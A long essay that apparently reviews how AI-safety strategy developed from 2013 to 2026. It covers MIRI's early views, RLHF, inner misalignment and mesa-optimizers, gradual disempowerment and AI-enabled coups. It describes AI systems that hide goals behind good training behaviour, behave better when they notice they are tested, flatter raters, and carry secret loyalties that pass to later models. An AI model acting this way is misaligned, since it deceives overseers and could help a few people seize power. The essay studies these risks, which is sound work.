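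These figures aren't enough to calculate r. We would also need to know how much research went into each model and how much of the improvement came from extra computing power. Grace had run into the same problem with chess programs.

### What the effort bought

Yudkowsky spent about a fifth of a researcher-year on this subject in early 2013. About 20 people wrote the main studies described above, and if each spent as long as he did, their total is about four researcher-years. This is a rough guess, and the true figure could easily be several times higher. Grants or staff records would give a better estimate. The guess also leaves out the cost of building the AI systems that supplied the data, which was vastly greater.

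This work has mostly improved the estimates for an old consideration. Yudkowsky had already explained in 2013 why the outcome depends on whether returns are above or below a threshold, and why an AI that needs no new chips could improve especially fast. He also asked how valuable smarter researchers are to an AI project compared with a thousand times as much computing power, which is the question behind the dispute over bottlenecks. He did not expect strong data on it.

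He was right about the data available at the time. The AI companies that Whitfill and Wu studied had hardly begun or did not exist, nobody had trained the models on OpenAI's curve, and no AI system could do enough research for anyone to measure the speed-up. Without this evidence, the early researchers could not have found these results in 2013.

After 13 years, specialists still cannot say which side of the threshold AI will fall on. This fits Muehlhauser's guess that useful evidence on an important strategic variable might take ten PhD theses' worth of work. However, the slow progress shows only that measurement takes a lot of work. It is little evidence of how hard new arguments are to find, because nobody in this line of work was mainly looking for them.

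The most likely exception is a proposal that Pachocki made with the data. AI companies would agree on a series of limits on pretraining loss, and each would promise not to pass the next limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. The idea is simple enough to explain in two sentences, and adopting it would change companies' plans. It depends on the discovery that a single number tracks much of AI progress, which nobody could have relied on in 2013. Kaplan welcomed the data but warned that companies could easily game the measure and that a cap on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Ivanov calculates that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the pattern in downloadable models holds elsewhere.

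## What machine learning showed that early researchers had not expected

In 2013, MIRI planned to work out the theory of a safe machine and then build one from it, or help somebody else do so. Companies instead built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by applying fairly simple learning methods with more data and computing power, and they looked for ways to make the results behave well.

Two ideas that became prominent after 2013 fit this history better than MIRI's plan did. One is that general AI might come from scaling up ordinary machine learning, so safety work should start from such systems. The other is inner misalignment, where a trained system pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. Both ideas should change plans and are not hard to explain, so they are a good test of whether early researchers missed easy insights.

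### What five people expected in October 2013

In the month after Muehlhauser's exchange with Dai, he and Yudkowsky met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a list of their disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, Yudkowsky rewrote several of his own positions, and all five approved the result, so it is probably fair to both sides.

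In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Muehlhauser said the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". So MIRI's leaders had considered machine learning, but they thought a machine built that way would be very hard to make safe. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from the start because they need guarantees about what it will do. Yudkowsky said that parts of a big conglomerate system might be reusable, but that probably nobody could fit a safe design on top of the whole.

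Nobody at the meeting described today's systems very well. Muehlhauser expected a patchwork, and Amodei talked about putting 80 modules together like Lego. Large language models instead get most of their abilities from one network that learns to predict text. Yudkowsky thought neural networks had "lost", but Steinhardt corrected him, calling them "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then said that researchers now preferred methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. That was also wrong, because the networks that came to dominate the field have internals that are notoriously hard to understand.

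Yudkowsky was more accurate about developers' incentives. He said that they look for an algorithm that works before they try to understand it, and that if understanding it is hard, they give up and use it anyway. For a chapter on machine ethics, he had once suggested to Bostrom the example of a bank whose neural network rejects black applicants even though it isn't given their race, because it uses something correlated with race. By his account, something very similar later happened.

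The critics were more accurate about what AI could do before it became dangerous. Steinhardt and Amodei found it plausible that people would build a system that answered questions in English without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky thought this might take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. Chatbots now answer questions in English, and nobody has built a Friendly AI in his sense. But they work nothing like the system Steinhardt described, which would translate each question into logic and consult a database. Companies also train the same models to carry out long tasks by themselves, which is closer to the goal-directed systems Yudkowsky expected.

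Steinhardt also expected people to find ways of giving machines goals that were too complicated to write by hand, since they would want machines to do complicated things. Yudkowsky asked who was working on this. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in 30 years. But less than four years later, in 2017, Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method in which people compare pairs of a program's behaviours and the program learns from their choices. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

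The objection that Yudkowsky raised at the meeting still applies to RLHF. He argued that a machine predicting people's reactions would naturally learn a category of things that make humans say "Yay", which would include every way of fooling them. A chatbot that flatters its users because they rate flattery highly has much the same fault.

### Starting from ordinary systems

A few months later, in a January conversation with Muehlhauser (MIRI 2014), Steinhardt suggested presenting the problem to other researchers differently, by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems cause. He argued that people were relying on autonomous systems more and more, so somebody had to work out how to prevent unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser replied that he had already written a draft along those lines, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about the framing.

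This is weak evidence that the approach was available within MIRI by 2013. It was only part of the idea, because people can worry about errors in ordinary software without thinking that such software will become generally intelligent. Steinhardt and Amodei took the approach further in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), written with Christiano and three others. The paper described possible accidents with machine learning systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it gets no penalty for doing so.

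Christiano made the stronger argument in a blog post the same year. He called an AI "prosaic" if people could build it without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. He argued that such an AI was a real possibility, that nobody knew how to make it safe, and that building it would not necessarily teach anyone how. He added that researchers could study the problem at once, since they already had early versions of the methods. He concluded that preparing for this case was a natural priority, even for people who thought general AI would probably need new ideas.

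Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, explains in *What just happened?* (2026), his critical retrospective on the field, that Christiano was arguing against two groups. One believed that nobody could do useful safety work before knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. The other, which included people at MIRI, believed that making prosaic AI safe was probably infeasible, and that the best hope was to understand intelligence much more deeply first.

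Christiano's argument did not require any evidence from after 2013. Muehlhauser had already said that machine learning was probably the fastest route, and it was a small step to conclude that somebody should prepare for it. The insiders had considered that conclusion and rejected it. They may have been right to doubt that such systems could be made safe, but if people were going to build them, working on something else was also unlikely to help.

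MIRI later put some effort into machine learning. It published a research agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) on eight problems in aligning advanced machine learning systems. Taylor et al. wanted solutions that would still work on systems far more capable than existing ones, and considered a method unsatisfactory if it depended on the system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy. MIRI was applying its old standard to a different kind of system.

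### The prediction did better than the plan

Ngo thinks the prediction behind prosaic AI has proved right, because AI has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamental discovery about how intelligence works. Few people expected this even several years after 2013. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document, never released, arguing that most progress would come from sheer computing power. Jan Leike made a similar case to DeepMind's safety team in 2019 and suggested that general AI was about six years away. As far as Ngo could tell, almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic except Shane Legg, one of its founders. By Ngo's account, Amodei and Leike both expected general AI to have arrived by now, so they were somewhat too optimistic about the speed of progress.

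The idea was easy to state but hard to be confident about. In 2019 it was still unpopular at one of the companies best placed to judge it, even though people there had six more years of evidence than the early researchers had.

Ngo has a much lower opinion of the research that followed. OpenAI's safety researchers first tried RLHF on simple tasks and then applied it to language models. In one test, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model over 100 times larger that had learned only from examples of good answers. DeepMind's safety researchers built a similar system called Sparrow. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said that the raw networks "were not that compelling to talk to" and that a real chatbot needed RLHF. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, used the same technique and drew billions of dollars into the industry.

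In 2013, Amodei suggested that whether an AI is safe might be correlated with whether it works at all. Yudkowsky replied that an AI has to work to be safe, but can work without being safe. RLHF is a partial exception to Yudkowsky's point, since companies adopted a safety technique because it made a better product. Ngo complains that this made safety research very hard to tell apart from research on making AI more capable.

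Christiano has defended the work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo responds by citing the comparison between the small model and the large one. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, points out that the small model had learned to please the same people who judged the test, but Ngo doesn't think this changes much. Christiano and Ngo disagree about how much later a popular chatbot would have appeared without RLHF, and the comparison cannot show that.

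Dai worried that Friendly AI research would draw people into building dangerous AI. If Ngo is right, this roughly happened, though mostly at companies and through engineering rather than through MIRI's mathematics. Dai's point took a few sentences to make and was public from the start, but it seems to have changed few people's plans.

Ngo also thinks Christiano's two groups left out a possibility. People could build an AI with ordinary methods that don't require understanding intelligence, and still use a deeper understanding of intelligence to make it safe. This suggests MIRI could have kept its theoretical research while no longer expecting safe AI to need a completely different design. Combining the two approaches is another simple idea, and researchers on both sides seem to have neglected it for years, although nobody yet knows whether it will work.

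### A goal that nobody chose

An experiment with a video game is a simple example of inner misalignment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to control a character that runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The program got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to play well, but when the researchers moved the coin, the program often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It could still dodge the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to get to the wrong place.

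The researchers had rewarded the program for exactly what they wanted, which was reaching the coin. But going to the far right earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal. The researchers could not tell from good scores which goal the program had learned.

Yudkowsky had been using an older example of the same thing since at least 2007. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it gave people desires for things such as sugar and sex rather than the goal of having descendants. Those desires led to descendants in the environment where humans evolved, but people now drink sweet sodas that make them ill and use contraception. At the 2013 meeting, when Steinhardt said that the human brain was robust, Yudkowsky brought up what happens when people leave their ancestral environment and encounter high-fructose corn syrup.

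He then came very close to the later idea. He described an AI that makes its owner happy by making the owner smile, and that covers everything with smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Steinhardt and Amodei thought such a machine would have to be strangely built. Amodei assumed that the programmers had designed its goal, and found it weird that they would choose such a brittle one. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers didn't know what its goal was, only that its behaviour had been good the last 10,000 times. He added that he was afraid the programmers would misunderstand the AI, not that the AI would misunderstand the world.

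This stated the main idea six years before the paper that made it famous. But Yudkowsky did not apply it to the technology that turned out to matter. When Amodei asked about a vision system that used neural networks and statistical learning, Yudkowsky said he was basically happy to put one into a Friendly AI, so long as it was well understood and made no decisions about what to do. He was much more worried about a "boiling soup of mutating algorithms" and thought very few methods at the time were like that. He did say he would worry more about that era's algorithms if they ran on a computer the size of the moon.

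Around 2016 Yudkowsky used the name "optimization daemons" for unwanted goal-seekers that arise inside a search for something else. That year Christiano discussed the related risk that a search for the best possible predictor might turn up an agent that predicts well for reasons of its own, and that could later use its position to influence whoever relied on the predictions.

Evan Hubinger and four colleagues brought these ideas together in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training is a search through possible networks for one that scores well. The network it finds might itself search through possible actions for ones that score well by its own standard. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its standard may differ from the one used in training, and they called the task of making the two agree "inner alignment". They separated this from the older problem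 of choosing the right standard for training, which they called "outer alignment".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that a varied task may favour a network that can work out a plan as it goes, because storing a ready-made response for every situation would take too much space. The worst outcome the paper considers is a network that behaves well in training to protect a goal other than the one it is being trained for. The network would have to care about what happens after the present round of training, understand that training could change its goal, and expect that threat to end at some point.

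In describing the treacherous turn, Bostrom had explained why a machine with a bad goal would hide it. Hubinger and colleagues gave the treacherous turn a more specific cause by showing how ordinary training might produce such a machine even when the goal it was trained on was good.

### Discovery or refinement

People disagree about how much of this was new in 2019. The idea appeared on a 2020 list of the field's insights since 2015, but Ngo credits the early LessWrong community with the idea that learned systems may have goals of their own, and says that people now find it hard to appreciate how novel it was.

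The documents support Ngo on the central thought. Yudkowsky had it as an analogy and, by 2013, as an example about AI. This fits Muehlhauser's claim that insiders already knew most of the easy insights, and his complaint that nobody had written most of them up clearly. In 2014, someone who wanted to understand the danger would have had to combine blog posts about evolution with an argument about smiley faces in a 62-page transcript.

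But the paper also defined the problem in terms that machine learning researchers could use, distinguished two failures that Amodei and Yudkowsky had talked past each other about, and gave conditions that people could check. This changed what some researchers worked on. If good behaviour is compatible with several goals, testing behaviour is not enough, and people have a reason to study how models work inside. By that standard the paper was probably a strategic insight, though a smaller one than it seems to readers who first meet the idea there.

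The paper had no experiments, and later experiments have confirmed only parts of it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. This shows that investigators can sometimes find a model's hidden goal, at least when it was planted as a test.

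Later that year OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules in secret. The rate of secret rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, and the researchers found that noticing this made it behave better. The rate may have fallen because the training gave the model better goals, or partly because the model got better at recognising tests. Neither experiment shows that a large model has acquired a lasting secret goal from ordinary training.

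More general evidence has been fairly encouraging. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) finds that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. A comment in *genericmodel's Shortform* makes a similar point about inner misalignment. Good behaviour has mostly carried over to situations unlike those in training, even as models went from about a hundred steps of reasoning in a row to millions. One might have feared in 2022 that it would not carry over. The commenter counts this as about one "bit" of evidence, enough to double the odds.

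In 2013, Muehlhauser guessed that an update of exactly this size might take ten PhD theses' worth of work. The size of the update is one person's rough impression, but if it is anywhere near right, years of experience with some of the most expensive software ever made have shifted at least one informed observer's estimate by only a factor of two.

### Mathematics, building or argument

Muehlhauser expected some strategic insights to come only from technical work on Friendly AI. He gave two example questions about designs that come close to a Friendly AI but are worse than an indifferent one. MIRI does not seem to have answered either question through its mathematics.

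One reason may be how MIRI chose its problems. At the October meeting, Steinhardt assumed that Yudkowsky saw the Löbian obstacle as a barrier that any safe AI would have to overcome. Yudkowsky said that it might never arise in a real system, or might have a very simple solution. He valued it because it was "crisp" enough for others to work on, and such problems were extremely hard to find. Choosing problems this way is sensible for getting mathematicians started, but work on a problem chosen because it is easy to state will not necessarily show how hard the whole task is.

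Muehlhauser had also hoped to learn about difficulty, and MIRI did eventually reach a conclusion about it. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI turned from technical research to policy. One reader welcomed the change, reasoning that nobody was likely to solve the technical problems fast enough given how quickly AI was advancing. More than ten years of technical work presumably contributed to this strategic lesson, but half of the reason was the speed of AI progress, which MIRI could have learned about by watching other people's work.

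Inner misalignment came from argument, starting with an analogy to evolution. Scott Garrabrant, one of the paper's five authors, was a mathematician at MIRI. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective credits the idea more to theoretical safety research than to practical machine learning, though no theorem led to it. The prosaic approach also began as an argument, but people came to believe its main premise because companies built the systems and they worked.

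MIRI's mathematics may have helped indirectly. Muehlhauser told the critics that technical problems attracted more brilliant people than strategy did, and that he wanted those people to think about strategy too. He was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence* and inviting workshop participants. Christiano had produced the main result of a 2012 workshop before he argued for prosaic AI, so at least one mathematician MIRI attracted did change the field's strategy. But he had been writing on LessWrong since 2010 and might well have done the same without any workshops.

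Muehlhauser was right that people would learn some things only by building systems. He expected those lessons to come from attempts to build Friendly AI, but they came mostly from commercial products, which companies funded for other reasons.

### Two verdicts on the early researchers' judgement

In the first post of a retrospective, Ngo describes the early LessWrong community as unusually clear-headed and puts much of the blame for what followed on people who cared too much about prestige. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky ran, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and OpenAI $30 million the next year. Ngo thinks MIRI's early warnings were good evidence of deep understanding and should have earned it far more funding.

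Dai disagreed in the comments, writing that people in general, MIRI included, are very bad at strategy. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Dai argued that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have gone towards that plan.

The 2013 transcript supports Dai's account of MIRI's earlier position. Muehlhauser himself raised the common objection that a non-profit was unlikely to build a safe AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one, and called it "quite a reasonable objection". Yudkowsky said that he did not think in those terms and just tried to direct resources at the problem. Karnofsky argued that the problem was much too hard for one hand-picked team and needed a whole academic field, like string theory.

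Yudkowsky estimated that only about a tenth of the work on Friendly AI concerned the AI's values. The rest was about building an AI to an unusually high standard, and he did not want it published because it would help careless people too. He said he would be much keener on Karnofsky's plan if he could see how everyone might learn to build a safe AI without somebody learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier.

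Ngo asked Dai for evidence that MIRI still had its old plan in 2016. Dai pointed to the earlier statements, the lack of a clear retraction, and a former employee who had told him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt at general AI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system that would carry out a particular task and would not have to embody human values. The case against MIRI is therefore weaker for 2016 than for 2013, when it is strong. Ngo also argued that even a bad plan was fairly harmless if its first step was to solve the theory, because MIRI would build nothing if it got stuck.

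Another commenter thought that Amodei and Christiano had predicted better than anyone else at the time. Ngo accepted that ordinary methods had taken AI a long way, but not that this made their research strategy good. Similarly, MIRI's leaders could know more of the arguments than anyone else, as Muehlhauser claimed, and still choose badly between them.

### Fruit that was there but not ripe

Someone at the October meeting already had most of these ideas, but nobody there could tell which of them were right. So it isn't quite accurate to say either that early researchers missed ideas they could have had in 2013 or that the ideas depended on later systems.

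The clearest example is whether machines would understand human values. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would have no reason to form the concept of what people really want, as opposed to what makes them approve. Steinhardt thought it would form that concept, because to predict people well it would have to separate the different reasons why they agree to things. A person's actual desires would be one of perhaps a thousand concepts it formed, and nothing would automatically make it act on that one.

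According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, training on human writing has given models an unexpected grasp of human values, though serious problems remain. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. *How hard a problem is alignment?* also reports a decline in concern over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models, but gives a guess that only 10 to 20% of the work of making AI safe is done.

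Steinhardt had therefore foreseen part of this by argument alone. He explained his argument in a few minutes, but it did not persuade Yudkowsky. About ten years later, evidence from systems that nobody could have built in 2013 persuaded others. A strategist with better judgement might have given Steinhardt's view more weight at the time, but more thinking would probably not have settled the question.

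MIRI's published summary listed a dozen disagreements, and several of them implied different research programmes. In 2013, funders could have paid a few people to work on the assumption that Steinhardt and Amodei were right, without first deciding who was. This would have cost little and been cheaper than waiting for the evidence.

Yudkowsky also said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because AI systems were easier to understand from the inside than he thought. Amodei replied that this seemed to be the centre of the debate. Researchers can now look inside a large language model and identify some of its concepts, but they still can't reliably identify its goals this way.

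## Dangers other than a sudden takeover by one AI

In 2013 the early researchers mostly worried about a single AI that would improve itself, become more capable than its makers and take over. Two papers in 2025 drew attention to other dangers. One describes how people could gradually lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures as AI takes over the work, and the other describes how a few people could use AI to seize power. Both arguments are easy to follow and rely very little on facts unknown in 2013. If the arguments were new in 2025, the early researchers had not found all the easy insights. Otherwise, the two papers are late write-ups of the kind that Muehlhauser thought the field lacked.

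### How people could gradually lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies and governments serve people. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people. Even a dictator needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so can't neglect them entirely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than voting, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

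Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People therefore make most of what the economy produces and buy most of it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to other jobs. AI could do nearly all mental work, including the jobs those workers would otherwise move to. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

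People who earn less buy less, so firms have less reason to make things for them. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result "relative disempowerment", in which people live well on investments or government payments, but most economic activity has little to do with them. In the more extreme result, "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

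Governments would change for a similar reason. The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to citizens because they needed citizens' taxes and military service. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would be in the same position. If its police and soldiers were also machines, they would not refuse orders or side with protesters.

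Culture has depended on people too, because ideas could spread only through human minds. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

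Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another would only move the problem from one to the other. If a government taxed AI profits to give everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, so their income would last only as long as the government stayed well disposed toward them. Meanwhile, companies that grew rich from AI could spend money on lobbying and advertising for more automation. If the government regulated culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they believe.

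People as a whole could lose control even if each AI system did what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems safe is not enough. They suggest measuring people's loss of influence, for instance by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. They also suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, faster democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopted them would fall behind those that did not. They admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

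### Earlier versions, from 1994 to 2023

Hanson had described much of the economic part 31 years earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He considered what would happen if people learned to copy human brains into computers before they could build AI from scratch. Such an "upload" could do a job, and anyone with the money could make more copies of it.

Suppose that contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that one uploaded lawyer finds life worth living on $20,000, and that the loan for a copy's computer and body costs $5,000 a year. Each new copy can pay its way until competition has pushed the wage down to $25,000. By then most of the original lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of the lawyers still working are copies of one person. Lenders would favour capable uploads who accepted low pay and hard lives, so those values would spread very quickly. (The figures are invented,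 but the reasoning is Hanson's.)

Hanson thought this could make nearly everyone better off. Total wealth would grow, and people who owned a mixture of investments could stop working and still get richer. But their descendants would own a shrinking share of the world's wealth, and would be "a rich but marginalized lineage". This outcome is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Hanson advised people to diversify their assets, and politicians to tax uploads rather than ban them if too many voters lost out. Some of the ideas may have been other people's, since he thanked ten people for earlier discussions of related issues, many of them on the extropians mailing list.

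Bostrom took a darker view of similar pressures. His 2002 list of ways humanity could lose its future included one in which evolution slowly erodes our core values. He noted that this could matter for policy even if it took a long time, because choices made soon might put us on that path. He developed the idea in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), where competition produces a complex and productive civilisation that contains nothing we would value. Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) retold one of Bostrom's scenarios, in which people hand one mental task after another to outside programs that do it better, until no conscious thought remains. Sotala added that AI systems with no duty to respect human life and property might outcompete those that tried to protect people.

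Dai gave the competitive scenario one sentence in the September 2013 exchange itself and credited it to Hanson. He thought Yudkowsky's fast takeover by one AI and Hanson's slower change, spread over many projects, were about equally likely. He agreed with Hanson that slower change would lead to competitive evolution, including a race into space that burns up resources to get ahead, but he thought this would be "a terrible outcome rather than an ok outcome".

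In the same year Christiano wrote an essay on why the future might be good. A later reviewer pointed out that it concerns much the same process as part of his best-known warning, *What failure looks like* (2019). In both, growth accelerates across the whole economy, and both are about how humane the economy stays. The 2013 essay was mostly hopeful, while the 2019 post describes how things go wrong if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what they want.

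The first half of Christiano's 2019 post is about measurement. Machine learning is good at goals that people can easily score, because it can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. It can learn by trial and error what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it would have much more trouble learning whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As AI gets stronger, police forces might therefore reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors might get advisers who only make them feel influential. People would fix some of these problems, but eventually they would need AI to help with the fixes, and that AI would also aim at a measurable target. The second half of the post is closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn, spread over many systems. Some AI systems would behave well because that is a good way to gain influence, and a crisis might make them all stop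 at once. Even without a crisis, machines might one day ignore a general's order.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano compared the situation to hiring 100 billion employees. He said people could not undo the change afterward, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to.

### What the 2025 paper added

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this history. They cite Bostrom, Hanson and Christiano, and say that one scenario in a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell "matches ours". In that scenario, automated companies trade mostly with one another until none of them has any commercial reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues say their work generalises earlier studies that looked at the economy or culture separately, and they thank Shulman and Cotton-Barratt for conversations and feedback. Christiano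 likewise wrote in 2019 that none of the concerns in his post were novel.

Kulveit and colleagues' most important addition for planning is their argument against counting on redistribution. Hanson's advice assumes that courts will keep protecting people's shares and that politicians will keep caring about voters, and the paper gives a reason why both might stop. Anyone planning to rely on taxes and a basic income would have to reconsider, or at least find another way to keep the government dependent on its citizens. The link between taxation and representation is old, and a standard book on oil states dates from 1987, so somebody could have made this argument in 2013. No public record shows how long it took to find.

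They also separated the danger from the problem of misaligned AI more clearly than Christiano had. His post describes what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", whereas in their account people can lose control even if engineers solve it. This difference matters to a funder because it means a perfect technical solution would still leave work to do.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Shulman questioned whether the slow version is stable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, but that if they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Another commenter, Rohin Shah, thought AI could help people reason better, so human judgment need not fall behind. Ngo later reread the post and became less confident in its sudden-breakdown scenario, because the scenario was too vague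 for him to work out what the systems would do.

Shulman's objection assumes that people want to reverse the change and can agree to do so. It applies less well to the 2025 version, in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and governments would each have reasons to continue. But they leave open the question, raised by his objection, of why extremely capable and obedient AI advisers would not warn their owners in time and help them coordinate.

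*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several gradual accounts, including this one, and points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But chip factories and power grids need working markets and fairly stable governments, so a society that was falling apart might stop improving its AI. This is a stronger objection to accounts that end in collapse than to relative disempowerment, in which the economy does very well.

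### How a few people could seize power

A coup usually needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse.

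They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey one person, and then ignore the law openly. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If that model later helped build military systems and newer models, it could pass the loyalty on, and nobody else would know until it was too late. Or the leaders of one project could keep the most capable model to themselves and use huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons. A fast intelligence explosion would make this easier, since a lead of a few months might be enough.

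These dangers don't depend on AI escaping human control. An AI that does exactly what its owner asks would be useful to someone plotting a coup, so some progress on controlling AI could make coups easier. The proposed remedies therefore concern who controls AI and what it will refuse to do. Companies could train models not to help with coups, even on the chief executive's orders, and let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. They could also share their strongest systems with several independent groups and publish the rules those systems follow. Governments could make sure no single official controls all the military's AI.

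Most of these measures resemble precautions that banks and armies already take against insiders, and a company could adopt several of them without waiting for its rivals. They are therefore more immediately useful than the proposals for gradual disempowerment, where anyone who acts alone puts themselves at a disadvantage. Secret loyalties are the hardest to address, because auditors would have to find a goal that a skilled insider had hidden.

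One reader replied that politicians might draw the wrong lesson. A leader who believed the argument might install allies at AI companies to ensure any coup came from the right side, or might speed up the race between the United States and China. The reader offered this as a thought without endorsing it, but it is a real drawback of publicising the idea. Another reader pointed out that only one person or small group can win such a struggle, so anyone tempted to join it should expect to lose.

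### Who had feared this before

People feared that somebody might use AI to rule everyone else long before 2025. Bostrom's 2002 list includes a repressive world regime. In a 2004 proposal for how a Friendly AI should choose its goals, Yudkowsky said the programmers should not hijack humanity's destiny or give people a motive to fight over the AI. In a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that new technology could make totalitarian rule last much longer. The coup argument also draws on the idea of a decisive lead, which Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence*.

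In this case the fear had already affected people's plans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Musk in 2017 that OpenAI's goal included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", meaning rule by whoever controlled the first artificial general intelligence. He added that Musk feared Hassabis might create one, and warned that Musk himself might end up with too much control. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

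The mechanism is harder to find in early writing. Hanson came close in 1994. He considered uploaded soldiers, who would not fear death if they had recent backups, but saw "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the change. He also asked whether uploads might revolt, and compared this to short people revolting against tall people, which doesn't happen because the two groups live and work together. But he did not ask what a ruler could do with a million copies of one loyal guard. In 2010 Shulman warned that groups of copies would sacrifice themselves for one another, and that this unusual unity could help them override human values. This is closer to the later argument, though Shulman was concerned more with the groups than with a person who might command them.

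In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then at FHI, published a research agenda on AI governance. It warned that surveillance, automated persuasion and autonomous weapons could shift power from the public to leaders and make totalitarian rule robust. Kulveit and colleagues made the point about soldiers and police a few months before the coups paper, so the general mechanism was in print by 2025. Davidson and his co-authors added the separate routes, especially secret loyalties that pass from one AI to the next, and listed what companies and governments could do about each.

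Even secret loyalties have a precedent in computer security. In 1984 the programmer Ken Thompson explained how a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, could insert a backdoor into other programs and copy the trick into every later version of itself. Someone who knew Thompson's lecture and expected AI to build AI could have combined these ideas to foresee secret loyalties in 2013, but there seems to be no public sign that anyone did.

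### Effects in 2025 and 2026

Both papers have led to further discussion. *Why do we need social singularity?* treats gradual disempowerment as a new class of scenario and cites several other works from 2025. This overstates the influence of the paper on gradual disempowerment, because one of those works, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, first appeared in 2024. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, published introductions to both problems in 2025.

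Davidson studied how fast AI will take off before he turned to coups, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Others have applied the coups paper's argument to new systems. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that models like Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a state. A small group might not need overwhelming force if it could disable important computer systems at the right moment.

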